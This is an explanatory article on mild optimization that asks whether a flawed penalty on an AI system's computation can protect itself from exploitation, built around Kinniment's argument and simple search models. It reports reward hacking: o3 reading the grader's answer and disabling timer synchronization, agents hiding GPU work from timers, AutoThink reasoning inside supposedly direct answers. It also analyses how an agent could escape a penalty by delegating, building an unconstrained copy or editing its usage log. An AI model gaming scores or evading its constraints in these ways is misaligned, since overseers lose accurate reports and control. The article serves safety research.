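# Can an imperfect penalty go unexploited because it weakens the search for its own loopholes?

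## What are penalties on optimization, and how can they fail?

A penalty on optimization is a term that designers subtract from an AI system's objective so that the system optimizes the rest of the objective less strongly. The penalty, which engineers also call a *regularizer*, may increase with the computation the system uses, the time it takes, or how far its behaviour departs from that of a model the designers already trust. Designers usually add one because the objective only approximates what they want, and the approximation is more reliable under weak optimization than under strong optimization. The penalty is also an approximation, and a capable system may find a way to evade it. According to the self-protection argument, however, a flawed penalty can go unexploited because it weakens the search for its own flaws.

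### Proxy rewards and reward hacking

Suppose a company asks a coding assistant to make a slow program faster. A grading program runs the assistant's code on some test inputs, compares the output with stored correct answers and times the run. The assistant's *policy* is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. For a language model, the situation is the text so far and the action is the next token, a word or piece of a word. The measured speed-up is the *proxy reward*, the score that the assistant is trained or instructed to maximise. The *true utility* is what the company wants, a program that does the same job faster on any input.

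The proxy and the utility agree when the assistant improves the program in ordinary ways, such as choosing a better algorithm. They diverge when it submits a program that looks up the stored answers, which is very fast on the test but useless on new data. *Reward hacking*, or specification gaming, is scoring highly on a proxy in unintended ways like this.

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a similar case. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, asked OpenAI's o3 to write a fast kernel, a small program that runs on a graphics processor (GPU). o3's code searched the running grader for the answer it had already computed and returned that answer. The code also disabled the synchronization the timer relied on, so the kernel seemed to finish almost instantly. Misunderstanding does not explain this, since o3 answered "no" all ten times METR asked whether the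 plan adhered to the user's intention.

How often this happens depends heavily on the task. METR found reward hacking in 0.7% of o3's runs on one broad suite of tasks, and more than 43 times as often on RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering problems. METR's possible explanations include the model's ability to read the entire scoring function on RE-Bench. The RE-Bench task with the most hacking again asked for speed. The goal was to shorten the run time of a script that fine-tunes a model, while keeping the resulting weights the same within a tolerance. *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results* gives METR's hacking rate on this task as almost 100%.

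Researchers have defined reward hacking precisely in more than one way. Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy *unhackable* if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. They prove that two reward functions satisfy this condition across all policies, including those that choose at random, only if one of the functions is constant. Nearly every useful proxy is therefore hackable in principle. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) instead sets a practical threshold, under which reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy the designers started from. An assistant that delivered modest real improvements before training and delivers lookup tables afterward meets this definition.

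Both definitions build on Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart: a measure that becomes a target tends to stop being a good measure. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on a Chinese reasoning model, gives an example from one training run, in which the reward kept rising while the model's performance on Codeforces, a competitive-programming site, fell.

### Mild optimization

One response is to improve the proxy, and another is to have the system pursue it less intensely. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) lists *mild optimization* among eight open research problems. It means pursuing a goal "without trying too hard", so that the system stops once the goal is pretty well achieved instead of searching for the absolute optimum. The paper's example of the opposite is a system told to make only 1,000 paperclips, which then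 uses every resource it has to make certain that there are 1,000 and that its sensors have not miscounted. The instruction limits the number of paperclips but not the effort the system puts in. In the programming example, a mild assistant would put in a better algorithm, confirm that the tests pass and stop, without searching the grader for ways to gain the last few microseconds.

Crude ways of limiting optimization already existed. Taylor and colleagues mention early stopping, in which engineers halt training before a model fits its data too closely, and the limits on search depth that make computer chess opponents beatable. They also discuss quantilizers, which pick at random from, say, the best 1% of actions. They add that many systems of the time optimized mildly only because they lacked the resources and ability to optimize harder.

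Taylor and colleagues could not offer a general penalty because "it is not yet clear how to measure optimization". Some metrics of something like optimizing ability did exist, but they knew of no attempt to use one to penalise excessive optimization. The penalties described below avoid the difficulty by penalising something that an engineer can count, such as operations or seconds. Each count is a proxy for search, and so is in the same position as the measured speed-up. In their 2016 agenda, Taylor and colleagues also say that, in the long term, a solution is unsatisfactory if it depends critically on the system's inability to come up with a particular strategy. Any imperfect penalty would have difficulty meeting that standard.

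### Penalties on computation, time and KL divergence

In the formulas that follow, U stands for the task score. It is the proxy reward, not the true utility.

A penalty on computation has the form

U − c·C

where C is the amount of computation the system uses and c is the price of a unit. Suppose the assistant earns one point for each multiple of the original speed and pays 0.1 points per thousand tokens of reasoning. If another 5,000 tokens would probably raise the speed-up from 3 to 3.3, they cost 0.5 points and bring in 0.3, so the assistant does better to stop. *Exploring Mild Behaviour in Embedded Agents*, an essay on agents whose own thinking is part of the world they act on, proposes penalties of this kind as a route to mild optimization. The essay points to an early implementation, adaptive computation time, in which a neural network decides at each step whether to go on computing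 and its training objective charges it for the time.

The common form today is the length penalty on reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes it as a regularization term used alongside a reward for accuracy. Some variants penalize length more on easy questions than on hard ones. The aim is usually to reduce the cost of running the model. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) notes that a reward based only on correctness is the same whether a correct answer takes 50 tokens or 2,000, and that length penalties remain the most direct and widely used remedy. Developers therefore have much experience with penalizing long reasoning, though they gained it for reasons other than safety.

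A penalty on time has the form

U(T) − λT

Here T is the time from the start of the work to the end of the task, which the agent chooses, U(T) is the score of the world at that time, and λ is the penalty per unit of time. If U has an upper bound, further gains eventually shrink while the penalty keeps growing at the same rate, so at some point the agent does better by finishing than by continuing. T includes time spent thinking as well as time spent acting.

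A KL penalty charges for distance from a *reference policy* π₀, usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward):

E[U] − β·KL(π‖π₀)

E[U] is the average score under the new policy π, and β sets the price of departure. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL for short, is the average, over outcomes x drawn from the new policy, of the difference in log-probability between the two policies:

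KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(x) · ln[π(x)/π₀(x)]

The divergence is measured in nats when it is calculated with natural logarithms. Suppose the assistant has two possible outcomes, an honest improvement and a timer exploit. The reference policy produces the exploit 1% of the time, and the trained policy produces it 50% of the time. The divergence of the trained policy from the reference is 0.5·ln(0.5/0.01) + 0.5·ln(0.5/0.99), or about 1.61 nats. For a policy that always uses the exploit, it is ln(1/0.01), or about 4.61 nats. Identical policies have a divergence of zero, and the true value is never negative. The divergence is not strictly a distance, because the order of the policies matters. Swapping the reference and trained policies in the first calculation gives 0.64 nats.

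Sources give different reasons for the KL penalty. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the Goodhart reason, which is that a policy that maximises a learned reward alone may exploit the errors in it. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) instead stresses that the penalty preserves the spread of the original model's distribution. Without it, maximising even a perfect reward would make a language model put all its probability on the single best-scoring text.

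Recent reports also differ on whether training needs the KL penalty. In *Lecture 10* of a 2026 course on training language models, Lambert reports that the penalty is disappearing from recipes for models that use tools. The Chinese models GLM-5 and Kimi K3 don't use it, and in one recipe that Lambert worked on, a small KL term made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward. *Ring-Zero* (2026), by contrast, describes a test on its developers' Ling-2.5-flash base model in which the reward crashed without the KL term and training stayed healthy with it. Both reports concern the stability of training, not whether the penalty keeps a policy away from loopholes.

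### Deliberation and training are separate searches

The assistant can come to use an exploit through deliberation or through training. When it deliberates on a task, it drafts and compares plans, and may notice that it can access the grader's answer. In training, a developer has the model attempt thousands of tasks, a grader scores each attempt, and an update makes the actions in high-scoring attempts more probable. Training can reinforce an exploit even if the model never planned to cheat. If one attempt in a thousand happens to exploit a gap in the timer, the update reinforces that behaviour, and later attempts use it more often.

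*CUDA-L1* (2025) reports such a case from training a model to write fast GPU code. The timer measured only the main stream, the queue where a program's work normally runs, and the model's programs opened additional streams that the timer did not measure. In the initial version, 82 of 250 programs (32.8%) did this, giving an apparent overall speed-up of 18 times. The count does not distinguish exploits the model reasoned out from those it found by chance, and the training update treats both alike because both earn reward.

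*Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019) distinguishes the training process, called the *base optimizer*, from a *mesa-optimizer*, a trained model that itself searches for ways to reach a goal. Safety properties of the base optimizer's objective may not carry over to the mesa-optimizer. For example, a model trained under a length penalty may have learned to be brief without aiming to save computation. METR makes the related point that o3 received no reward for its scores on METR's tasks, so its cheating there is evidence of what it had learned in training.

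A penalty can therefore restrain one search without restraining the other. A penalty on reasoning tokens shortens deliberation, but the developer may still run as many training attempts as before. It may even favor the exploit, because code that fetches a stored answer can take less thought than a better algorithm, and the shorter attempt then scores better on both terms of the objective. The KL penalty, in its standard use, limits how far training moves the policy from a reference model. It does not limit how long the finished model may think, and a model that stays close to a reference that reasons at length will also reason at length. The time penalty, as written above, covers an agent's deliberation and action within one task but not earlier training.

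### Evaded penalties and obeyed penalties

A system *evades* a penalty when the meter reads low while the real quantity is high. If the meter counts operations on the assistant's own processor, the assistant can run the computation on another machine. Taylor and colleagues worried about systems that "outsource computation to the physical world". KL meters can also read low, because training software estimates the divergence from samples. Hugging Face's *Training FAQ*, part of the documentation of a widely used training library, warns that the estimate can fall below zero under some text-generation settings. The penalty then becomes a bonus, which can be much easier to collect than the intended reward.

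AI agents have found several ways to cheat a timer. Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026) had agents speed up 235 GPU programs in *SOL-ExecBench*, a benchmark from the chip maker NVIDIA, and flagged 14.5% of the submissions for reward hacking. Some submissions moved work to threads or streams that the timer did not cover. Others computed the result once, during the correctness check, and returned the saved copy during the timed runs. A few replaced the timing function itself. The timer measured the speed of the program, which was the task score, and the agents were not penalized for their own computation. These cases are therefore good evidence that agents can exploit a timer, but only indirect evidence about penalties on search.

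A token count can also overstate how much useful thinking a model does. In *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), a length-based reward pushed a model towards longer reasoning on hard questions, and with enough training the model reached the length by repeating itself. Tokens are therefore an unreliable measure of thinking even when a system has no reason to hide its thinking.

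A system can *obey* an accurately measured penalty and still do harm if the harmful behaviour incurs little of it. Taylor and colleagues give the example of a satisficer, an agent that accepts any plan above a set threshold. If it is told to make at least 1,234,567 paperclips with 99.9% probability, the first plan it considers may be to make as many as physically possible. That plan meets the threshold, so the agent stops searching, as intended. Similarly, if the grader's answers are in an open file, the coding assistant can read them using few tokens and little time, so its penalty will be low even when both are counted accurately.

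Better measurement repairs a penalty that the policy evades, but it doesn't help when the policy obeys the penalty and still exploits the reward. In the two-outcome example, if the exploit scores one point more than honest work and β is 0.1, moving from 1% exploitation to 100% raises the average score by 0.99 and adds a penalty of only 0.46, even with the divergence computed exactly. Hugging Face advises keeping the KL between 0 and 10 nats during training. A policy could stay within that range while always showing a behaviour that the reference policy would show once in 22,000 attempts.

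## What is the argument that a flawed penalty protects itself?

The self-protection argument grew out of an older idea that a system which optimizes mildly will put less pressure on every part of its objective, including parts that its designers got slightly wrong. In the older version, mildness protects some other penalty, while in the self-protection argument it protects the same penalty that makes the system mild.

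### Mildness as protection for a different penalty

*Mild optimization*, an article on AI alignment in the online encyclopedia Arbital, uses the example of an AI system told to paint one car pink. Its designers may add a penalty on impact, meaning its changes to the rest of the world. A system that maximises its objective will then push the measured impact as close to zero as it can. Suppose the measure counts the objects in the workshop that move during the job. Painting normally moves a few, such as a ladder and some brushes. A maximiser might lower the count further by locking the staff out so that they can't move anything, which is a bigger intrusion than moving a ladder. A mild optimizer stops once the count is fairly low. According to Arbital, this puts less pressure on the measure, so the system is less likely to break one that has a subtle flaw.

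The mildness in this example does not come from the impact penalty. Arbital treats low impact and mild optimization as complementary and recommends that designers aim for both.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) gives mathematical support for the claim that weaker optimization makes a flawed objective less harmful. In its model, the proxy reward carries limited information about the true reward. A sufficiently capable agent that maximises the proxy causes a catastrophe, and would do better to ignore the proxy. But if designers constrain the agent's capabilities enough, the same proxy can raise performance above its present level, a result the paper calls Goldilocks' law. The designers set this constraint from outside, and the agent in the model cannot loosen it. An agent may be able to loosen a penalty inside its own objective, so the result does not apply directly to such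 penalties.

### Kinniment's argument

Megan Kinniment applied the idea to the penalty itself in a 2022 post, *Exploring Mild Behaviour in Embedded Agents*. Her argument rests on four premises:

1. The agent's thinking is part of the world that its goal refers to.
2. A charge for thinking makes it optimal for the agent to search less.
3. Any such charge will have loopholes, and some of the agent's highest-scoring strategies will use them.
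4. An agent that searches less is less likely to play those strategies.

So even a poorly specified penalty on thinking partly protects itself from exploitation, as long as it makes the agent somewhat mild to begin with.

An agent whose thinking is part of its world is an *embedded agent*. A chess program's objective covers only the position on the board, not the processor that chooses the moves. But a real system runs on a physical chip, and its objective can also refer to that chip. Kinniment notes that embeddedness can lead an agent to tamper with its own reward signal, preserve itself against its designers' wishes, or gather resources for self-improvement. She asks whether designers could also use embeddedness to direct some of the agent's optimization at the optimizer itself.

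A penalty on thinking might do this because comparing plans takes computation. The agent weighs the likely gain from considering another plan against the penalty for doing so, as the coding assistant did with its 5,000 extra tokens. It still maximises its total score, but it does so by settling for a fairly good plan. In Kinniment's simplest model, the agent takes the first plan above a threshold, and a larger penalty lowers the threshold. She warns that the effects may be less simple and less safe for more complicated agents.

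Kinniment also suggests such an agent might have no reason to rewrite itself. A satisficer may accept a plan to replace itself with a maximiser if the plan meets its threshold. Her agent is already a maximiser, and it behaves mildly because mild behaviour scores highest under its objective. But the penalty in her model has no flaws. If it had a flaw, the agent could raise its score by building a successor that the penalty did not cover.

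Loopholes are likely because thinking is hard to define. Kinniment describes an ideal penalty as one that would hold the agent responsible for thinking it delegates or leaves to successor agents, but not for all future human thinking. She considers such a penalty very difficult to specify.

Two other Arbital articles explain why a strong optimizer would tend to find the gaps. According to Arbital's *Edge instantiation*, the highest-scoring solution is often an extreme one that the designers would not recognise as what they meant. If an objective counts smiling faces, for example, the maximum is an enormous number of microscopic ones, because the objective does not constrain their size. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* adds that when designers penalise one bad solution, the next-best solution is often a close neighbour that the penalty misses. In the article's example, an AI with the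 goal of human happiness plans to give people heroin. When its programmers penalise that, it turns to cocaine, and after further patches it plans to pay humans to administer the heroin.

According to Arbital, this pattern should appear when a system searches for anything that achieves its goal, the domain is too complicated for designers to describe every alternative, and the objective does not fully capture what they value. An agent that can write and run its own programs under a computation penalty fits that description. A commenter on the article agreed with the basic view, but doubted that anyone would build an advanced system by maximising a goal and adding ad hoc penalties, because the approach looked "totally doomed". But developers already add length penalties when they train reasoning models.

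A reward for not thinking has failed in this way. Hybrid reasoning models can either reason at length or answer directly, and developers often train them with a larger reward for a correct direct answer. Gan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking-Based Non-Thinking*, examined one such model, AutoThink. A response counted as direct if it began with the marker that normally ends the reasoning. The model learned to write that marker first and reason afterwards, using words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively". On problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, its supposedly direct answers averaged 10,845 tokens after the first stage of training, against 11,976 for answers classed as reasoning. Gan and colleagues trained their own model with a length limit on direct answers, based on the length of the final write-ups it produced after reasoning. Its direct answers to the same problems averaged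 995 tokens.

AutoThink therefore supports the premise that a penalty on thinking will have loopholes. It does not show whether the penalty can protect itself, because training found this loophole, and the penalty did not restrain the search that happens in training.

The last premise, that searching less makes the agent less likely to exploit a loophole, relies on the same reasoning as the pink-car example. The very best strategies are a small share of what the agent could do, and finding them usually takes a long search, so an agent that stops early will usually settle on something more ordinary.

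### Why the argument is not circular

The argument can sound circular: the agent does not exploit the penalty because it searches little, and it searches little because it has not exploited the penalty. Kinniment's main example shows how the order of events avoids this problem. She imagines an agent with a deliberately poor penalty on computation. The penalty makes the agent somewhat mild at first, but the agent can evade it by moving computation elsewhere. Such an action is an escape, since it lowers the penalty on later decisions and perhaps on the current one. It is likely to be extremely good by the objective that the designers wrote down.

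On the first time step, however, the agent has not yet delegated anything, so the penalty applies to all of its thinking, including any that might lead it to delegate. It therefore does best to carry out the first plan it finds that is good enough, meaning that the penalty for further deliberation would probably outweigh the gain. If many honest plans are good enough, the agent will probably find one before it finds delegation. It then starts the next time step with the penalty still in force, and the same reasoning applies again. Its earlier choices of honest plans therefore keep it mild at each later step.

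Some invented numbers illustrate the possible effect. Suppose the agent considers plans in random order. One plan in five is honest and acceptable, and one in 1,000 is a delegation plan, which the agent would also accept. If the agent takes the first acceptable plan, it will choose delegation about 0.5% of the time. If thinking carries no penalty and the agent compares 5,000 plans before taking the best, it has a 99.3% chance of finding a delegation plan, which it would then choose.

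The protection lasts only while the agent remains under the penalty. After one complete escape, the agent goes back to full maximisation. Even a small risk of escape at each step adds up over a long series of decisions.

The order of events also does not protect against a loophole that cancels penalties the agent has already incurred. If the coding assistant can edit the log of the tokens it has used, it can erase the penalty for the thinking that led it to the log. An agent that expects to do this has no reason to limit its thinking.

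### The unconstrained copy

One reader of the post objected that the agent could build a copy of itself without the constraint. The goal requires the agent to think efficiently, but this requirement doesn't apply to the agents it creates. The reader thought extending the goal to those agents would be hard and might limit their capabilities, though it might also be feasible and safe.

Other work on safety measures supports the objection. In *The AI must tolerate your safety measures*, Yudkowsky (2017) argues that an AI indifferent to a safety measure in its code will tend to leave that code out when it modifies itself. *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* describes a similar problem with some impact penalties, in which a robot builds a second robot that can do what the penalty discourages the first from doing.

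Kinniment replied that her post was about exactly this kind of problem. She thinks a penalty on thinking would be very difficult or impossible to specify well, and she chose computation as an example of a poor one. She sees building an unconstrained copy as another loophole, like delegation, and thinks a penalty that makes the agent mild also makes it less likely to use that loophole.

Her reply is convincing if the agent would need a long search to come up with the copy, but much weaker if building a copy is an obvious way to save effort. Arbital compares this to a very intelligent person who gets lazy and builds an AI to do the work, because that is easier and takes only limited effort. The wish to save effort then favours the loophole. Arbital describes this as the key subproblem of mild optimization. A satisfactory definition of mildness would have to exclude building a second AI that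 optimizes hard, even when building it takes little effort.

Delegation is already routine for some AI models. In *APEX-Accounting* (2026), a benchmark of accounting tasks, Claude Fable 5 started subagents in 89% of its runs, with an average of 4.9 per task. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.5 did so in 12–13% of runs. The paper attributes heavy delegation to the models' preferences, since the models that delegated most did not gain most from the software the test ran them in. These subagents were not a way of evading a penalty, but a penalty that counted only the main agent's tokens would miss their work, and a model with this habit would hardly need to search for the loophole. A penalty on elapsed time would keep growing wherever the computation happened.

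Kinniment did not expect a straightforward version of her proposal to produce stable mildness in real agents. She was most confident in the general claim that an agent whose goal depends heavily on its own thinking may behave in ways that have no equivalent in unembedded agents. She was very uncertain whether designers could use this in practice, and described herself as weakly to moderately positive about the research direction. She left open, among other questions, how much a penalty would reduce capability, how strong it should be, and how the computation used in training affects the argument.

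### A fallback instead of a main defence

Even if a flawed penalty can protect itself, designers may not want to depend on that. Arbital advises them to make every part of a system as flawless as possible, tolerate no known flaws, and then build fallbacks in case a flaw remains. Arbital's *Non-adversarial principle* compares a fallback to the containment shell of a nuclear power plant, which engineers build in case the core melts down, without planning to let it melt down. By this standard, self-protection is a reason to hope that a carefully designed penalty will survive a flaw its designers missed, but it does not justify deploying a penalty with a known flaw.

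Arbital also objects to any main plan in which "the AI searches, but doesn't find anything". Such a search may cover kinds of strategy the designers never imagined, so they could not be confident they had ruled out every escape. A penalty on thinking partly meets this objection because it shortens the search, rather than only blocking what the search might find.

The search still takes place, however. Arbital's *Directing, vs. limiting, vs. opposing* distinguishes between keeping a system from thinking about a domain where its goals are unsafe and letting it think there while trying to make a harmful search fail. A general penalty on thinking does not keep the agent out of any domain. If the agent happens to consider a loophole, it will probably score it highly and use it. Designers would therefore still depend partly on a short search finding no loopholes, which Arbital accepts only as a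 second line of defence.

### Conditions for the argument to succeed

For a flawed penalty to protect itself, four things must hold:

- **The penalty charges the search that matters.** If training finds the loophole, as it did with AutoThink, a charge on the model's deliberation may come too late. The charge must also reach every part of the deliberation. Arbital points out that one strongly optimizing stage can be enough to bring back extreme solutions, even if the agent as a whole accepts any plan that is good enough. In practice, a computation penalty would probably charge for carrying out a plan as well as for choosing it. Kinniment expects this to favour simpler and faster plans, and a loophole may be one of them.
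- **Acceptable honest plans are common.** In the numerical example, if only one plan in 1,000 were honest and acceptable, instead of one in five, the agent would choose delegation half the time. Designers can make more plans acceptable by raising the price of thinking, but the agent may then do best to give up. Kinniment gives the example of an agent facing puzzles so hard, or a penalty so high, that its optimal amount of computation is zero.
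- **Loopholes are rare among the plans that the agent considers first.** Their share of all possible plans matters less, because an agent that stops early never reaches most of those plans. Real agents do not consider plans in random order, and a model that habitually starts subagents will think of delegation early.
- **The agent does not already know a loophole.** If it learned one in training or on an earlier task, it can use it with almost no search, and the penalty then gives no protection. A strong suspicion may be enough to cause trouble, since an agent that expects to find a very valuable loophole may judge that further search is worth the price.

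## Will an agent that pays for thinking stop before it finds a loophole?

An agent's chance of running into a loophole depends on how many plans it considers before accepting one, which depends on how much utility it loses by thinking. In *Exploring Mild Behaviour in Embedded Agents*, Kinniment works out how the number of plans depends on this loss in a simple case. Her model contains no loopholes, but they are easy to add, and the extended model shows how much protection a given loss provides.

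### The stopping rule

Kinniment compares the agent to someone playing a slot machine. For a fixed fee, the machine prints a ticket worth a random amount between 0 and 1, with all amounts equally likely. The player can buy any number of tickets but can cash in only the highest. If tickets were free, the player would do best to keep printing them until one was worth 1. Because each ticket costs money, the player should eventually settle for a good one.

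An agent choosing a plan is in the same position. Each ticket is a plan, the number on it is the plan's task score, and the fee is the search cost c, the amount the penalty charges for considering one more plan. Let z be the score of the best plan so far. The next plan beats z with probability 1 − z, and when it does, the improvement is on average half the remaining distance, (1 − z)/2. The expected gain from one more draw is therefore

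(1 − z) · (1 − z)/2 = (1 − z)²/2

The agent should stop when this gain is smaller than c, which happens once

z > 1 − √(2c)

With c = 0.02, the threshold is 0.8. One plan in five exceeds it, so the agent draws five plans on average, for an average total charge of 0.1. The plan it accepts scores 0.9 on average, which leaves 0.8 after the charge. If c is above 0.5, the charge for even the first draw exceeds the plan's expected score, so the agent does best not to think at all.

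This rule looks only one draw ahead, which can be a mistake. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) shows that an agent choosing which computations to run before it acts tends to stop too early if it looks only one computation ahead, because changing its mind may take several computations, none worth doing alone. It also proves that stopping is optimal if the one-step rule would stop now and in every situation that further thinking could lead to. Kinniment's agent never loses its best plan, so once z passes the threshold it stays past it, and the one-step rule is optimal.

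The model makes the strong assumptions that every draw comes independently from the same distribution and carries the same penalty, that the penalty measures the search perfectly, and that the agent knows all this. Economists have long used the same rule for problems such as looking for a job or the lowest price. *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi, 2025) applies it to language models without assuming that the distribution is known. Each generated answer is a draw, and its value is the score given by a separate network called a reward model. The algorithm keeps a deliberately high estimate of the threshold and stops when an answer beats it. On two standard sets of prompts, it matched the reward from generating a fixed number of answers and keeping the best, with 15–35% fewer generations. Because the estimate is high, an agent unsure of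 what it might find will tend to search somewhat longer than one that knows the distribution.

### Adding loopholes to the model

Suppose that a share ε of the draws are loopholes, each scoring above any honest plan, and that the agent doesn't anticipate them. (This extension is an illustration and does not come from Kinniment's post.) The agent keeps the same threshold, since it expects only ordinary plans, and it takes a loophole if it happens to draw one. On each draw it finds a loophole with probability ε and an acceptable honest plan with probability (1 − ε)√(2c). The chance that the decision ends in a loophole is therefore

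ε / (ε + (1 − ε)√(2c))

The results for ε = 0.001, or one loophole in a thousand draws, are:

| Search cost c | Threshold | Average number of draws | Average score of an accepted honest plan | Chance of taking a loophole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1% |
| 0.125 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.2% |
| 0.02 | 0.8 | 5 | 0.9 | 0.5% |
| 0.0002 | 0.98 | 48 | 0.99 | 4.8% |
| 0.000002 | 0.998 | 334 | 0.999 | 33% |

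Kinniment's main claim holds here, since an agent that pays more for thinking takes fewer loopholes. Raising c from 0.0002 to 0.02 cuts the risk to about a tenth and lowers the average score of honest plans only from 0.99 to 0.9. Raising it further to 0.5 cuts the risk to 0.1%, but the agent then takes whatever it thinks of first, and its honest plans score 0.5 on average. The risk falls towards ε but not below it, because even the first plan may be a loophole. The agent avoids the risk entirely only if c is so high that it doesn't think at all.

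The risk depends more on ε, the share of draws that are loopholes, than on c. If ε were one in a hundred instead of one in a thousand, the risk at c = 0.02 would be 4.8%, the same as with the rarer loopholes at c = 0.0002. A tenfold increase in ε cancels a hundredfold increase in c.

The protection also comes from accepting worse plans, and hardly at all from searching efficiently. If an agent stops as soon as it finds either an honest plan from the top 1% or a loophole, it has a 9.1% chance of ending up with a loophole. If it always draws 100 plans and keeps the best, the chance is 9.5%. The method that Kalayci and colleagues report aims for the same reward with fewer draws, so a reduction like theirs would add little safety by itself.

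### Repeated decisions

A 0.5% risk per decision grows to 39% over 100 decisions and about 99% over 1,000. Kinniment lists three ways to keep the total low: a very small chance of escape at each step, a limited number of steps, or another technique that keeps the agent mild.

In the model, charging the agent for thinking cannot by itself make the chance of finding a loophole small enough for a long run of decisions. At c = 0.5, the agent takes its first idea every time, and the total risk over 1,000 decisions is still 63%. To hold that risk to 1% at c = 0.02, designers would need to make loopholes as rare as two in a million draws.

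These totals treat each decision as an independent draw from the same distribution, which may be too pessimistic. If designers are unsure whether the penalty has a loophole, a long record without escapes is some evidence that it doesn't. An escape also adds to the danger only if it lasts. If a company restarts its coding assistant from the same weights for every task, each restart puts the assistant back under the penalty, unless the escape changed something outside the session, such as the program that counts tokens.

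An agent may also escape only part of the penalty, and Kinniment thinks partial escapes could reinforce one another. After one, the agent has less reason to be mild on its next decision, so it searches harder and becomes more likely to evade the rest.

As a rough illustration of the pace, suppose that in the model each partial escape hides three-quarters of the agent's computation from the meter, cutting the effective penalty to a quarter of its previous level. Each escape then roughly doubles the chance of another. Starting from c = 0.02, the agent makes about 200 decisions on average before the first escape, 100 more before the second, 50 before the third and 25 before the fourth. Its designers would see a long quiet period and then several escapes close together. Kinniment warns that cycles like this could produce sharp changes from mild behaviour to full maximisation. Adjusting the strength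 of the penalty might trigger one, as might a change in how rewarding the agent expects various actions to be.

### An agent that knows escapes exist

So far the agent has come across loopholes only by accident. Suppose instead it knows that one draw in a thousand would free it from the charge for good. Under the charge, each decision is worth 1 − √(2c) to it after costs, or 0.8 when c = 0.02. Without the charge, it could search until it had a nearly perfect plan, worth about 1. Escape therefore saves √(2c), or 0.2, on each of N later decisions. One more draw costs c and finds an escape with probability ε, so hunting for one pays when

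εN√(2c) > c

which is the same as N > √(c/2)/ε. With c = 0.02 and ε = 0.001, this means more than about 100 later decisions. The hunt would take 1,000 draws on average and cost 20 points, and saving 0.2 points on each of 100 decisions is also worth 20.

Raising the charge for thinking, c, makes each draw in the search for a loophole more heavily penalized, but it also makes escaping the charge more valuable. As a result, the job length above which searching is worthwhile rises only with the square root of c. Quadrupling the charge from 0.02 to 0.08 raises this threshold from 100 decisions to 200. At c = 0.5, the highest charge at which the agent does any work, the threshold is 500. An agent with a longer job than that would do better to search, whatever the charge.

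This calculation compares an all-out search for an escape with staying under the charge forever. The agent can also keep working but hold out for better plans, since each extra draw might turn up an escape. If it plans ahead optimally, the share of honest plans it accepts falls by about 0.1 percentage points for each decision still to come. With 100 decisions ahead, it accepts one honest plan in ten instead of one in five, and its chance of escaping on the current decision is 1%. That chance is 2% with 150 decisions ahead and about 9% with 190. Beyond about 200, the agent turns down nearly every honest plan until it finds an escape. Because most of the change comes as the number of decisions ahead nears 200, testing the agent on jobs of 150 decisions would give designers little warning of how it would behave on jobs of 220.

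The agent acts on its own estimate of how common escapes are, which may be wrong. If it believes they are ten times as common as in this example, the threshold for an all-out search drops to ten decisions.

### Directed search

Kinniment's agent draws plans at random, but a capable agent chooses what to think about. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald did much to develop the theory of this choice, *rational metareasoning*, in the late 1980s and early 1990s. They assigned each computation a value, which *Learning to select computations* (2017) defines as the expected improvement in the decision from running that computation and continuing optimally, minus the cost of all the computation. A rational agent runs the computation with the highest value and acts when none has a positive value.

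The search for loopholes can be modelled using Weitzman's (1979) *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, in which a searcher faces closed boxes, each with its own opening fee and range of possible rewards. She opens as many as she likes and keeps the best reward. Each box has a *reservation price*, the sure reward that would leave her indifferent between taking it and opening the box. The optimal policy is to open boxes in descending order of reservation price and stop when the best reward found exceeds the reservation price of every box still closed. If the boxes are all alike, this policy reduces to Kinniment's threshold.

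When the options differ, the best order in which to try them can be surprising. In Weitzman's example, a research department can develop two technologies but use only one. Alpha costs 15 to develop and saves either 100 or 55, with equal probability. Omega costs 20, takes twice as long, and has a one-in-five chance of saving 240 and otherwise saves nothing. With interest, developing alpha alone is worth 55.5, and omega alone only 19.7. Yet the department should try omega first, because success would make alpha unnecessary and the department can still develop alpha if omega fails. Weitzman writes that, in general, "low-probability high-payoff situations should be prime candidates for early investigation".

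A hunch about how to escape a penalty can be treated as a box that yields R points with probability p and otherwise nothing. Weitzman's formula gives such a box a reservation price of R − c/p, where c is the number of points the agent gives up to examine it, and the agent examines the option with the highest reservation price first. Suppose c is 0.02 and the agent has ten decisions to make after the present one. An escape is worth 3 points to it, 1 for the present decision and 0.2 for each of the next ten. If the agent thinks an escape has a 1% chance of working, its reservation price is 3 − 0.02/0.01 = 1. Ordinary plans have a reservation price of 0.8, so the agent examines the escape before any of them. With 1,000 later decisions instead of ten, a chance of one in 10,000 would be enough for the escape to come first.

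Directed search is a serious problem for the self-protection argument, which relies on the agent finding an acceptable honest plan before it finds a loophole. An agent that deliberately looks for loopholes can find one first, and it needs only a faint suspicion to start looking. The argument still works for loopholes that the agent doesn't suspect, since it cannot direct its search towards them.

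The reservation price also doesn't depend on how bad an idea's bad outcomes are, because a searcher can leave a poor option unused. Thinking about a reckless escape takes no more effort than thinking about a harmless one. Hay and colleagues similarly note that the effort needed to simulate an action usually doesn't depend on how good the action would be, whereas someone who tries actions in the real world suffers the consequences of the bad ones.

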